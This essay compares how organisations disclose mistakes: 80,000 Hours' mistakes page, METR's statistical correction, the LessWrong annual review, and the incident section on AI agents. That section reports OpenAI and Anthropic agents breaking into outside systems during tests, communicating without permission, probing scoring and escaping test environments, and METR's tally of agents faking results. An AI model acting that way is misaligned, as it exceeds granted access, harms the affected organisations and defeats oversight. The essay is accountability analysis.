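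### Career advice that 80,000 Hours took back

The 80,000 Hours page, which covers 2012 to 2022, has the best examples of strategic mistakes. For years the organisation's main career guide recommended that readers begin their careers by building "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that would let them do more good later. Some of its most engaged readers concluded that they should go into consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups.

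In its review of 2017, 80,000 Hours said that these were rarely the best early options for people who wanted to work on the problems it considered most important. It thought most of those people should enter a priority field directly or perhaps go to graduate school. It also said it had put too much weight on flexible career capital, which is useful in many jobs, and too little on the kind useful for particular problems.

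80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the main article later that year. A year later it had drafted two major articles but published neither, because its chief executive had too little time to write. The old article was still online and still misrepresented the organisation's views, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had criticised it for this. 80,000 Hours agreed with the criticism, added a note at the top of the article, and said it should have done so a year earlier. It also said this could happen again because it had hundreds of pages of old content and about one full-time person for written work.

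80,000 Hours titled the first entry "People misunderstand our views on career capital", which partly blames readers. But it had also ranked consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top of a list of careers, so readers had understood that page correctly. Its views had probably changed too, because it mentions that some priority fields had come to need committed people more urgently, which made years of preparation less valuable. The entry doesn't separate these three errors (unclear writing, a bad ranking and an outdated assumption), or estimate how many people followed the advice or how much it harmed them.

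A smaller entry from 2018 is directly about AI safety. Early that year, people in the field told 80,000 Hours that an aspiring AI safety researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. In its written advice, 80,000 Hours put the threshold at the top ten. Some people it had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations, but it wasn't confident enough in the new ones to tell them to switch. It thought they would be fine, since graduate study in machine learning leads to other good jobs. The page has no later entry on how these people did or which threshold was right.

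80,000 Hours lists 52 mistakes and problems on its mistakes page, including smaller items. About 13 concern what it told people to do or believe, and most of the others are about hiring, planning, software and internal management. The page includes strategic errors, though 80,000 Hours often describes them as failures of communication. In 2015, for example, it worried that it had led some people to turn down valuable jobs. Its early articles had oversimplified the argument that someone else would do the job nearly as well, and it hadn't corrected the misunderstandings.

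On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours reports that some time before 2019 an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person being advised published work that they later regretted, because it might contribute to dangerous technology. This may be the most serious harm on the page, but the entry is one of the shortest. It is two sentences long, shorter than the discussion of abandoned searches for office space, and describes no remedy. There may be good reasons to say little about dangerous research or a private conversation, but a reader can't learn much about the quality of the advice from two sentences.

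### How much did the advice change?

For years, 80,000 Hours measured its success by the number and importance of the career changes it caused. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the most valuable changes claimed in the 2018 review, in more detail, what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave the organisation a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two.

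80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. It reviewed its records and decided that five of the career changes in its highest categories did not meet its new standard. The error was about what would have happened without the programme, as was GiveWell's error about how many children would get vitamin A anyway. An outsider found this one by interviewing people, which other organisations could copy cheaply.

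Even a correct count of career changes would not show whether the new careers were better. That depends on the strategy behind the advice, and the largest strategic question for 80,000 Hours has been how much to emphasise AI.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours listed as a mistake that it had seemed too focused on AI between about 2017 and 2019. Engaged community members in an informal poll thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did. It responded by promoting a wider range of problems and careers. In a July 2022 note, it said its recent content had probably underemphasised how high a priority AI was.

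In early 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its proactive effort to helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The wrong impression that some readers had got in 2018 was close to this later position.

That doesn't prove they were right in 2018, or that the 2025 change was wise. But the entry only compares what readers believed with what the staff believed, and 80,000 Hours doesn't ask in it whether the staff had given AI too little weight. Five of CEA's entries have the same limit. They cover conferences, a handbook, a website and courses that did not fairly represent the movement's different causes, most often because they gave too much space to AI and other long-term risks. CEA regrets presenting its own preferences as the movement's, but does not discuss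 whether those preferences were correct.

### From standing pages to occasional reviews

In April 2026, more than three years after its last update, 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* page still said there might be further updates. By August, 80,000 Hours had replaced this with a notice that it no longer maintains the page, that it continues to learn from its mistakes internally, and that its organisational reviews are now the best public source. 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI after the last update, so the page covers neither that decision nor any later dispute, such as a forum post, listed under the EA Forum's *Criticism of effective altruist organizations*, that urged it to remove OpenAI from its job board.

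General reviews are a weaker substitute for mistakes pages, because an organisation can discuss a problem in them without deciding whether it made a mistake. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) says a long period of interim leadership was challenging and made ambitious plans harder. It also says the new focus on AGI has gone well internally, citing more energy and excitement among staff. Staff enthusiasm is poor evidence that a strategy is right, though in September 2025 it was still too early to say much about the strategy's effects on the world.

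A review of a single project can be more informative. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) published figures for its new video programme on AI risk. It had expected the first long video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and the first two both did much better than expected. Including staff time, they cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of viewing. These figures are useful to anyone thinking of funding similar videos, though they don't measure what viewers did afterwards. As with GiveWell's lookbacks, the organisation itself chose what to review.

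### AI safety organisations

Standing mistakes pages seem to be rarer at organisations that work mainly on AI safety, but the evidence is limited. A general web search on December 4, 2026 that included the names of three of the eight organisations below found no such page at any of them.

| Organisation | Main work | Standing mistakes page |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Research and public outreach on superintelligence | None found; occasional admissions elsewhere |
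| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | None found |
| Epoch AI | Data and research on AI trends | None found |
| Apollo Research | Testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour | Not searched |
| Center for AI Safety | Research, training and advocacy | Not searched |
| Future of Life Institute | Policy and advocacy | Not searched |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Running LessWrong | Not searched |
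| MATS | Training new safety researchers | Not searched |

A single search can easily miss a page with an unusual title, so "none found" is weak evidence that no page exists. Organisations can also report errors in other ways. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports them through corrections.

MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) has made one of the broadest admissions in the field. It was founded more than twenty years ago and describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligent AI as a technical problem. On its page about itself, MIRI says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". This describes an outcome, which could have happened even if MIRI had made good decisions, and doesn't identify a decision that it should have made differently.

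More specific admissions are harder to find. In an article for *TIME*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for international limits on AI training, which governments would back with force if necessary. A MIRI employee accepted in a forum discussion that the article's wording about airstrikes was a mistake, because MIRI hadn't anticipated how readers would take it, but didn't regret the policy. Someone would have to know about that discussion to find the comment, whereas a standing page would list it with MIRI's other mistakes.

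Other people's criticisms sometimes go further into strategy, including which research was worth doing, a subject that mistakes pages mostly avoid. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asked people in the field whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Four said research had been too theoretical and not empirical enough, and two pointed to MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agents. These are opinions from a small group, and MIRI might disagree with them.

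The Sentience Institute, a research group on the edge of the field that studies attitudes to animals and to the moral status of AI, does have a standing mistakes page. It modelled the page on those of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, but its criteria are broader than GiveWell's because they include mistakes that are visible only in hindsight. The page's 30 entries run from 2017 to 2022 and include payroll errors and the failure to choose a book title that might have sold better.

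One of them concerns a 2021 survey, for which the institute registered ranges that it was 80% confident would contain the results. It changed the wording of four questions after making the predictions but did not revise them, so those four predictions did not match the questions in the survey.

### Reasons for and against keeping a page

The organisations say they publish mistakes mostly to be accountable to the people they affect. None of them has set out a full case against mistakes pages, so readers have to infer their reasons for publishing less from remarks about evaluations, staff comments and fundraising.

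Staff time is the most common reason given for not publishing evaluations. CEA says it lacked the capacity to publish detailed evaluations of some discontinued projects, and still thinks it made the right trade-off. In the comments on *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, the reviewer reports that Max Dalton, then CEA's executive director, put accountability to the board and funders ahead of accountability to the public, and generally thought public evaluations weren't worth the resources. This is reasonable if only the board and funders need the information, but it doesn't help someone who is deciding whether to take CEA's advice.

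Dalton did, however, prefer keeping an imperfect mistakes page to having none.

Publishing can also hurt individuals. The reviewer says that CEA was reluctant to criticise people and organisations in public, even though such criticism is often the most useful part of an evaluation. The Sentience Institute tells readers that it leaves out a small number of mistakes to protect privacy. Giving the exact number would make the omission easier to assess without identifying anyone.

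After some staff comments caused a controversy in 2017, 80,000 Hours decided to check public comments more carefully, though it recognised that this would reduce communication with its community. It also worried that a correction could be exaggerated as it spread. The simplest way to correct the impression that it cared only about AI would have been to write that most effective altruists should not work on AI. But a similar statement it once published about earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had spread in a much stronger form than it intended. This is a good reason to word a correction carefully, but a weaker reason to leave the mistake off a list.

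Legal risk is a plausible reason for leaving something out, but it is poorly documented, and none of the three effective altruism groups cites it. A November 2023 post, listed under the EA Forum's *Criticism of work in effective altruism*, argues that the legal structure of effective altruism organisations discourages them from sharing information. When several projects belong to one legal entity, an admission by one could create trouble for the others. 80,000 Hours and CEA shared a legal entity when FTX collapsed.

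An organisation that expects most of its projects to fail may also find it hard to write a mistakes page. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI says it wants the freedom to try unusual projects that each have a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. Most of these projects will fail even if MIRI chooses well, so a list of all the failures would make it look incompetent. A list of only the "real" mistakes would depend on MIRI's own view of which bets had been reasonable. MIRI could avoid this problem by publishing its estimate of each project's chances before starting, but it would then give up some of the freedom it is asking for.

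## Corrections by METR and incident reports by AI laboratories

An organisation that publishes measurements can more easily decide what counts as a mistake, because a calculation can simply be wrong. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, corrected one of its calculations in March 2026. AI laboratories often have no such clear standard. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders could check only part of it.

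### METR's modelling mistake

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon of an AI system. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

To estimate it, METR has each system attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

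Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β should be those that best fit the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation also included a penalty on β², which favoured flatter curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to avoid fitting noise. METR concluded that this one, which had made every curve slightly too flat, was not well motivated.

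This distorted the 50% horizons of strong and weak systems in opposite directions. A strong system succeeds at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve must cross 50% at a longer task length to match its overall success rate. For a weak system, the crossing point moves towards shorter tasks. The 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), was generally too low for all systems. With h at 12 hours, for example, it is about 71 minutes if β is 0.6 and 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

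Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the longest at the time, is now 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR made the correction on March 3 and noted it in one line of the update log on its main results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That line doesn't give the size or direction of the change. The full explanation followed on March 20, with a chart of the old and corrected values for every model. METR also lists the correction in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

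METR does not explain how it found the mistake, as GiveWell did when it corrected its first lookback. This matters because a mistake caught by a routine check suggests fewer remaining errors than one that somebody noticed by chance. But METR did accept that one clear mistake raises the possibility of others, and tested how much its other choices affected the results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
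|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the correction) | Down by up to 20% |
| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Allowing for errors in the human task times | Down by perhaps 30% for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

The mistake therefore mattered less than several choices that were not mistakes. Most of the alternatives also lower the newest 50% horizons, so people who suspect that METR's headline figures are too high can cite its own analysis. The choice of tasks creates even more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

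### Did anyone who used the old figures revise their work?

There is little sign that METR's corrections reached the work that uses its figures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so corrected figures can reach its readers once Epoch AI updates the data. In the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher used time horizons to reassess forecasts she had made in January 2026 and found them much too conservative. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also uses METR's data to grade its forecast.

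A 20% error is small for most such uses. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over nine months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress. It could change a claim about whether one new model beats another, but it is unlikely to change a claim about whether progress is fast.

Anyone can check the correction, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outsider refitted the public data with a different statistical model. A statistician who does some work with METR welcomed the attempt in the comments and agreed with the author's way of calculating 80% horizons. METR's March analysis includes a type of curve that another analyst, Gus Hamilton, had already fitted to METR's data.

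METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, partly to stop AI developers from training on them, so outsiders can redo the statistics but can't rerun most of the tests.

METR also issued an update, dated February 24, 2026, to its study of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity. An update can add evidence without correcting an error, so this one doesn't by itself belong on a list of METR's mistakes.

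### The incidents

The incident disclosures are much harder to compare. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When others were told | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Mainly July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 | Hugging Face announced it on July 16; OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 | Partial: METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, and Hugging Face published its own analysis |
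| Access to a Medicare portal | June 18 | Not established | US government told on September 10 | None found |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 | None found |

Each delay consists of the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell others. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to notice its involvement but disclosed it quickly once it knew. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI to discover its own part in the attack, and it went public two days after that. Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then, so OpenAI was deciding whether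 to admit its part, not whether to reveal the attack itself.

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its incidents, but it published them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which had prompted it to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner for leaving the tests connected to the internet. The State of AI reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The public might never have learned of those two if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

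The Medicare case involved a website of the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The government was told 84 days after the access. Without the date of discovery, nobody can tell how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it, and these failures would reflect very differently on the company.

On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about another case, in which agents had hijacked a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Without that date, the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the legal deadline, which Fortune (2026) gives as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. Two members of Congress had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused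 to answer.

Unlike most records of error, Anthropic's disclosure includes the number of cases searched. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate has limited meaning because many of the runs may never have had a working internet connection. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes the review as a search for models that had reached the internet from tests, so it could have missed other kinds of failure.

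A company's account can look better confirmed than it is when other outlets repeat it. The OECD's register of AI incidents lists the Anthropic case as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). An AI generated the entry's text from a news article about Anthropic's own announcement, so the entry adds no independent evidence.

### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement about Hugging Face, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. It did not mention any earlier warning.

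OpenAI staff gave a less flattering account at a security conference on August 5, describing activity going back to May. Three weeks later the company published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders handling a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the unauthorised communication or understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

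This is the most informative admission in any of the incident reports. It identifies a specific failure: people who had seen the problem did not get the information to the people deciding what to do about it. Someone who read only the original July statement would have thought the problem began during a single internal test.

On July 28, OpenAI said that its review had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach, though it mentioned a small number of lesser cases involving accounts on other services. The Medicare access had happened 40 days earlier. The statement is compatible with OpenAI either not knowing about that access or knowing about it and judging it less serious.

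OpenAI kept the July statement online with dated updates above it, which makes these comparisons possible.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra had earlier shown through interviews that 80,000 Hours overstated its effect on careers, but in this investigation OpenAI controlled most of the evidence.

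The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings from May. They agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated it.

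OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Readers can't measure how much difference the pressure made, but they can take it into account because the investigators disclosed it.

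On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning selected by OpenAI. After they complained that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger one, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test the new set, they took 100 random messages that agents had sent and tried to trace each to a record. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

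The larger set improved the report. The investigators had first mistaken one agent's name for a phase in a group project, and realised their error only on the third visit. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that the models broke in to get the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The records were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a small part in the attack. They expect it made errors they did not catch. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

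The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report. In a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their task. The two reports came out on the same day, so a casual reader could easily assume that one had verified the other. OpenAI also used the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding, but CrowdStrike acted as an adviser.

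Hugging Face had its own evidence of what happened on its servers, so it provides a partial check on OpenAI's account. Its analysis, published in July, contains code and technical evidence that OpenAI's report lacks, according to Forlini. The analysis can't show what OpenAI's staff knew in May.

Critics wanted investigators to have much more access. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for editorial independence and the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, argues that nuclear and aviation companies also have trade secrets to protect, yet outsiders still get access to their systems. The Decoder's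 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and study their training data.

Outsiders can check METR's own correction much more easily than OpenAI's account of when its staff first noticed a problem. Anyone can download METR's data and recalculate a time horizon without permission, but checking OpenAI's account would require internal messages that only OpenAI can provide.

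### Strategic judgment in corrections and incident reports

METR's correction is good evidence of statistical competence and honesty, especially since it made the newest headline figures less dramatic. It doesn't show whether time horizons are the right thing to measure, or whether publishing them leads to better decisions about AI. It also doesn't address the concern of one of the measure's main authors, who thinks many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

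Incident reports come closer to reviewing strategy because they sometimes describe decisions. OpenAI restarted dangerous tests in July after repairing a system, although the people in charge had not fully understood the system's earlier misuse. A reader can see the decision, some of what the company knew, and the result. To judge how bad the decision was, the reader would also need to know how risky it looked at the time, ideally from a written estimate made before the tests resumed.

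The facts of the breach don't settle the larger question of whether OpenAI should be building such models at all. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and argues that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities. On that view, it is better for a company that investigates and publishes its failures to encounter the danger first. Someone who favours a slowdown can accept every fact in the reports and reply that OpenAI helped create the danger it warns about. The disagreement depends on what other developers would have done if OpenAI had held back.

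Better data on incidents could show whether some laboratories' precautions work better than others'. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Calculating failure rates from such a list would require a count of runs from every laboratory, like Anthropic's count of 141,006, and a shared definition of an incident.

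## The LessWrong annual review

AI strategists make much of their case in essays, many of them published on LessWrong. These essays rarely contain a calculation that an outsider could repeat. Every winter since 2019, LessWrong users have revisited posts from an earlier calendar year and voted on which were the most valuable. The site describes this annual review as something like its peer review process. The posts are between about eleven months and two years old when the review starts, so the initial excitement has faded and readers have had time to find flaws.

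The review has two advantages over a mistakes page. The posts are public and dated, and readers can see the whole set that voters chose from. The review's main weakness is that voters judge how important a post was, and nobody has to decide whether its claims were true.

### From nomination to final vote

The review of 2024 posts opened on December 1, 2025 and had three phases:

1. In two weeks of preliminary voting, users nominated posts. A post needed at least two positive votes to go further.
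2. In a month of discussion, users wrote reviews, which are special comments that evaluate a post. A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote.
3. In about two weeks of final voting, users had to skim a post's reviews before they could finalise their vote on it.

The LessWrong team treats the result as a strong indication of which posts to honour, but keeps some editorial discretion. It picked fifty posts from 2024 for its "Best of LessWrong" page.

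Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10, and a vote of strength 9 costs 45. Each extra unit of strength costs one point more than the last, so the price of a vote of strength n is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

The review uses a form of quadratic voting, in which the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength. Voters can strongly support a few posts, but doing so leaves them with far fewer points for others.

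A voter who gives a 9 to six posts, a 4 to twenty and a 1 to thirty uses 6 × 45 + 20 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 500 points, the full budget. A seventh 9 would bring the total to 545, and LessWrong would then scale all the votes down proportionately. If it multiplies each vote by 500/545, every 9 becomes about 8.3 and every 4 about 3.7.

Some users' votes also count for more. In earlier reviews, LessWrong tripled the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma (the score users earn when others upvote what they write). Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong team member who has run several of the reviews, writes in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) that he disliked this arbitrary cutoff. He thought it gave too much power to people with 1,000 karma and too little to people who had shown good judgment for much longer.

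LessWrong now multiplies each review vote by the user's "strong vote power", the weight of that user's strong votes elsewhere on the site. Users reach a power of about 6 fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have 14. A vote of strength 9 counts for 54 from a user with a power of 6 and 126 from a user with a power of 14. Each additional point of power takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before, which limits the gap between users.

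The votes that count most therefore come from the people whose writing the community has liked most. Arnold calls karma "a pretty messy indicator" of judgment, and it doesn't measure accuracy about AI. To protect anonymity, LessWrong publishes the votes without the multipliers, so outsiders can't recalculate the weighted ranking.

### Who takes part

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
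| Posts written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed at least once, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |
| People who cast at least six votes | 161 | 135 |

Nearly nine in ten posts never got a nomination. LessWrong added the preliminary vote because the number of posts to consider had grown from about 1,500 in the first review to 4,250 in the review of 2021 posts.

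More than 60% of voters cast fewer than six votes. Five votes of strength 9 use only 225 of the 500 points, so the budget can't have constrained these people. The quadratic point system affects only the minority who vote on many posts. One user complained that 500 points is too many because only very active users can use them all, which gives those users more influence. This is somewhat justified, since heavy voters have presumably read more of the posts. But the ranking depends a great deal on perhaps 150 people, and on the roughly 100 who write the reviews.

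Searches on December 4, 2026 found no announcement of the review of 2025 posts. All seven earlier reviews opened between November 21 and December 5, so this one was not yet late.

### Reasons to wait a year

The LessWrong team argues every year about whether the review is worth the time, and has always decided that it is. The staff member who announced the review of 2024 posts is one of the team's more sceptical members, but made a good case for it. Proofs and experiments can rarely settle the questions discussed on LessWrong. Even when an experiment on an AI model is easy to repeat, it is often unclear how relevant the result is to whether AI will kill everyone. Someone therefore has to go back to the ideas that excited people and ask whether they still make sense, and whether readers could have caught any errors at the time.

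The review also attaches criticism to the posts it honours. *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, the winner among the 2023 posts, is about keeping AI systems safe even if they try to defeat the precautions. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, responded with a review called *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Arnold did not fully agree with Wentworth's review, but said it had changed his worldview more than any other. LessWrong shows Wentworth's disagreement to people skimming its page of winning posts, as it does with other critical reviews that get at least ten karma. GiveWell lookbacks and laboratory incident reports rarely include an opponent's best argument on the same page.

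Some authors revise or review their own work. Arnold counted at least four people who updated a post for the first review, though two of them, including himself, worked for LessWrong. In the next review, Alex Turner rewrote his post on why AI systems might tend to seek power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a separate review of his own argument that even gradual AI progress could leave one group with a decisive advantage.

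One reader worried that rewriting old posts would make them harder to evaluate, because later readers wouldn't know what earlier commenters had been responding to. LessWrong had partly solved this by 2020. When an administrator marked a change as a major revision, readers could choose earlier versions from a menu, and comments on the old text had an icon. GiveWell's mistakes page doesn't have this feature for individual entries.

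### Does the vote differ from ordinary popularity?

Two months of work would add little if the review only reproduced the original karma totals, and there is little evidence that it does more. The 2018 post with the most karma, a post-mortem on the website Arbital, was not among the posts featured in the first review. But LessWrong changed the weight of ordinary votes during 2018, so karma totals from that year are not fully comparable with each other. Arnold thought that simply requiring someone to have used a post and be willing to endorse it had made a big difference.

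A more recent analysis, *Rats just wanna have fun* (DirectedEvolution, 2026), supports this. DirectedEvolution used an AI coding tool over a weekend to look for patterns in LessWrong posts, and found that the year-end reviews particularly favour technical depth. Topic and style explained only a little of the variation in karma, while the author's identity explained quite a bit more. Good writers may keep writing good posts, or readers may be kinder to names they know. The analysis can't separate these explanations, and both could also apply to the review. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts how well people can evaluate work like this, wrote the top post of 2024 and five others in the top fifty.

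Even a large difference between karma and review votes would need careful interpretation, because a post about a new law may be accurate and very useful the week it appears but of no interest a year later.

### Did reviewers check predictions?

*AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate between forecasters who expected powerful AI at very different dates, ranked ninth among that year's posts. The forecasters can't all have been right, but the post's single rank covers them all. Voters may have rated it highly because it set out the disagreement well, because it changed their plans, or because they thought one of the participants was correct. The final vote took place about fifteen months after publication, too soon to test most of the dates. Reviewers could have checked any early signs the participants had named, but the procedure doesn't require this, and the ranking doesn't show whether anyone did.

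Other parts of the 2023 ranking have the same limit. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's article for *TIME*, came sixth. That advice has not been tested by events, and people who reject it might still consider the article important. The ranking also includes opposite verdicts on responsible scaling policies, which are companies' commitments to add safeguards or pause as their AI systems become more dangerous. *RSPs are pauses done right* came 158th and *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* came 210th, but this order doesn't show that the policies are good.

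Two posts that did check older claims finished outside the top fifty. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?*, about an old argument over how suddenly AI might improve, came 98th. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, about a mistake in a book by Yudkowsky, came 113th. Comparing a claim with the facts was not enough to put either post near the top, though both may just have been narrower or less well written than the winners.

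In its instructions, LessWrong encourages reviewers to tell voters about a post's effects, such as how many people they sent it to and what it helped those people understand, or how it changed their own plans. In the opening lines of about fifty reviews of 2024 posts, most reviewers discuss whether the argument persuaded them, whether they still use the idea, or how well the author wrote. One gave a post a 4 partly because it was "big if true". Another gave a 4 to a post on an important question and would have given it a 9 if the author had argued better.

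A few reviewers compared claims with later events. One, who was developing a technique for producing egg or sperm cells in the laboratory, wrote that a post on human enhancement was largely accurate for its time but had announced one capability too early. By early 2026 the technique still wasn't ready for use in humans. A reader assessing a strategist needs reviews like this, in which someone who knows the subject gives a verdict on a specific claim. The reviewer's stake in the technique is a reason for some caution, though the correction was against the reviewer's interest. In the final ranking, a verdict like this affects only a post's single vote total, which also reflects votes for style, usefulness and agreement.

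During the review of 2019 posts, someone polled readers on how much credence they gave to 26 claims from the posts. The polls separate belief in a claim from admiration for the post, but they still measure readers' opinions, so a popular mistake would do well in both the polls and the review.

### Prestige

Arnold thought the first review had identified good posts fairly well, but he worried that people were voting on how prestigious a post should be. He believed prestige on LessWrong mostly followed truth and usefulness, so this had probably not made the results much worse.

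The ballot had contributed to the problem. LessWrong planned to print the winning posts as a book, so voters had to use a single vote to express both whether a post was valuable and whether the community should present it to the world. One voter said they had voted against an essay largely because of what its author had done, and because they thought including it would send a bad message to vulnerable people. Arnold did not blame the voter, since LessWrong had asked everyone to combine their considerations. He wanted the next review to separate truth, usefulness and effects on reputation, perhaps with a survey. LessWrong still asked voters for a single judgment of each 2024 post's importance as an intellectual contribution.

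In a later discussion, Arnold said that he had hoped to learn from the review whether LessWrong was accomplishing important things, but that he hadn't really been able to. The review seemed to select posts that people liked reading, which isn't the same as selecting work that turned out to matter. He also worried that publishing votes could turn the review into a contest over what the "cool people" thought.

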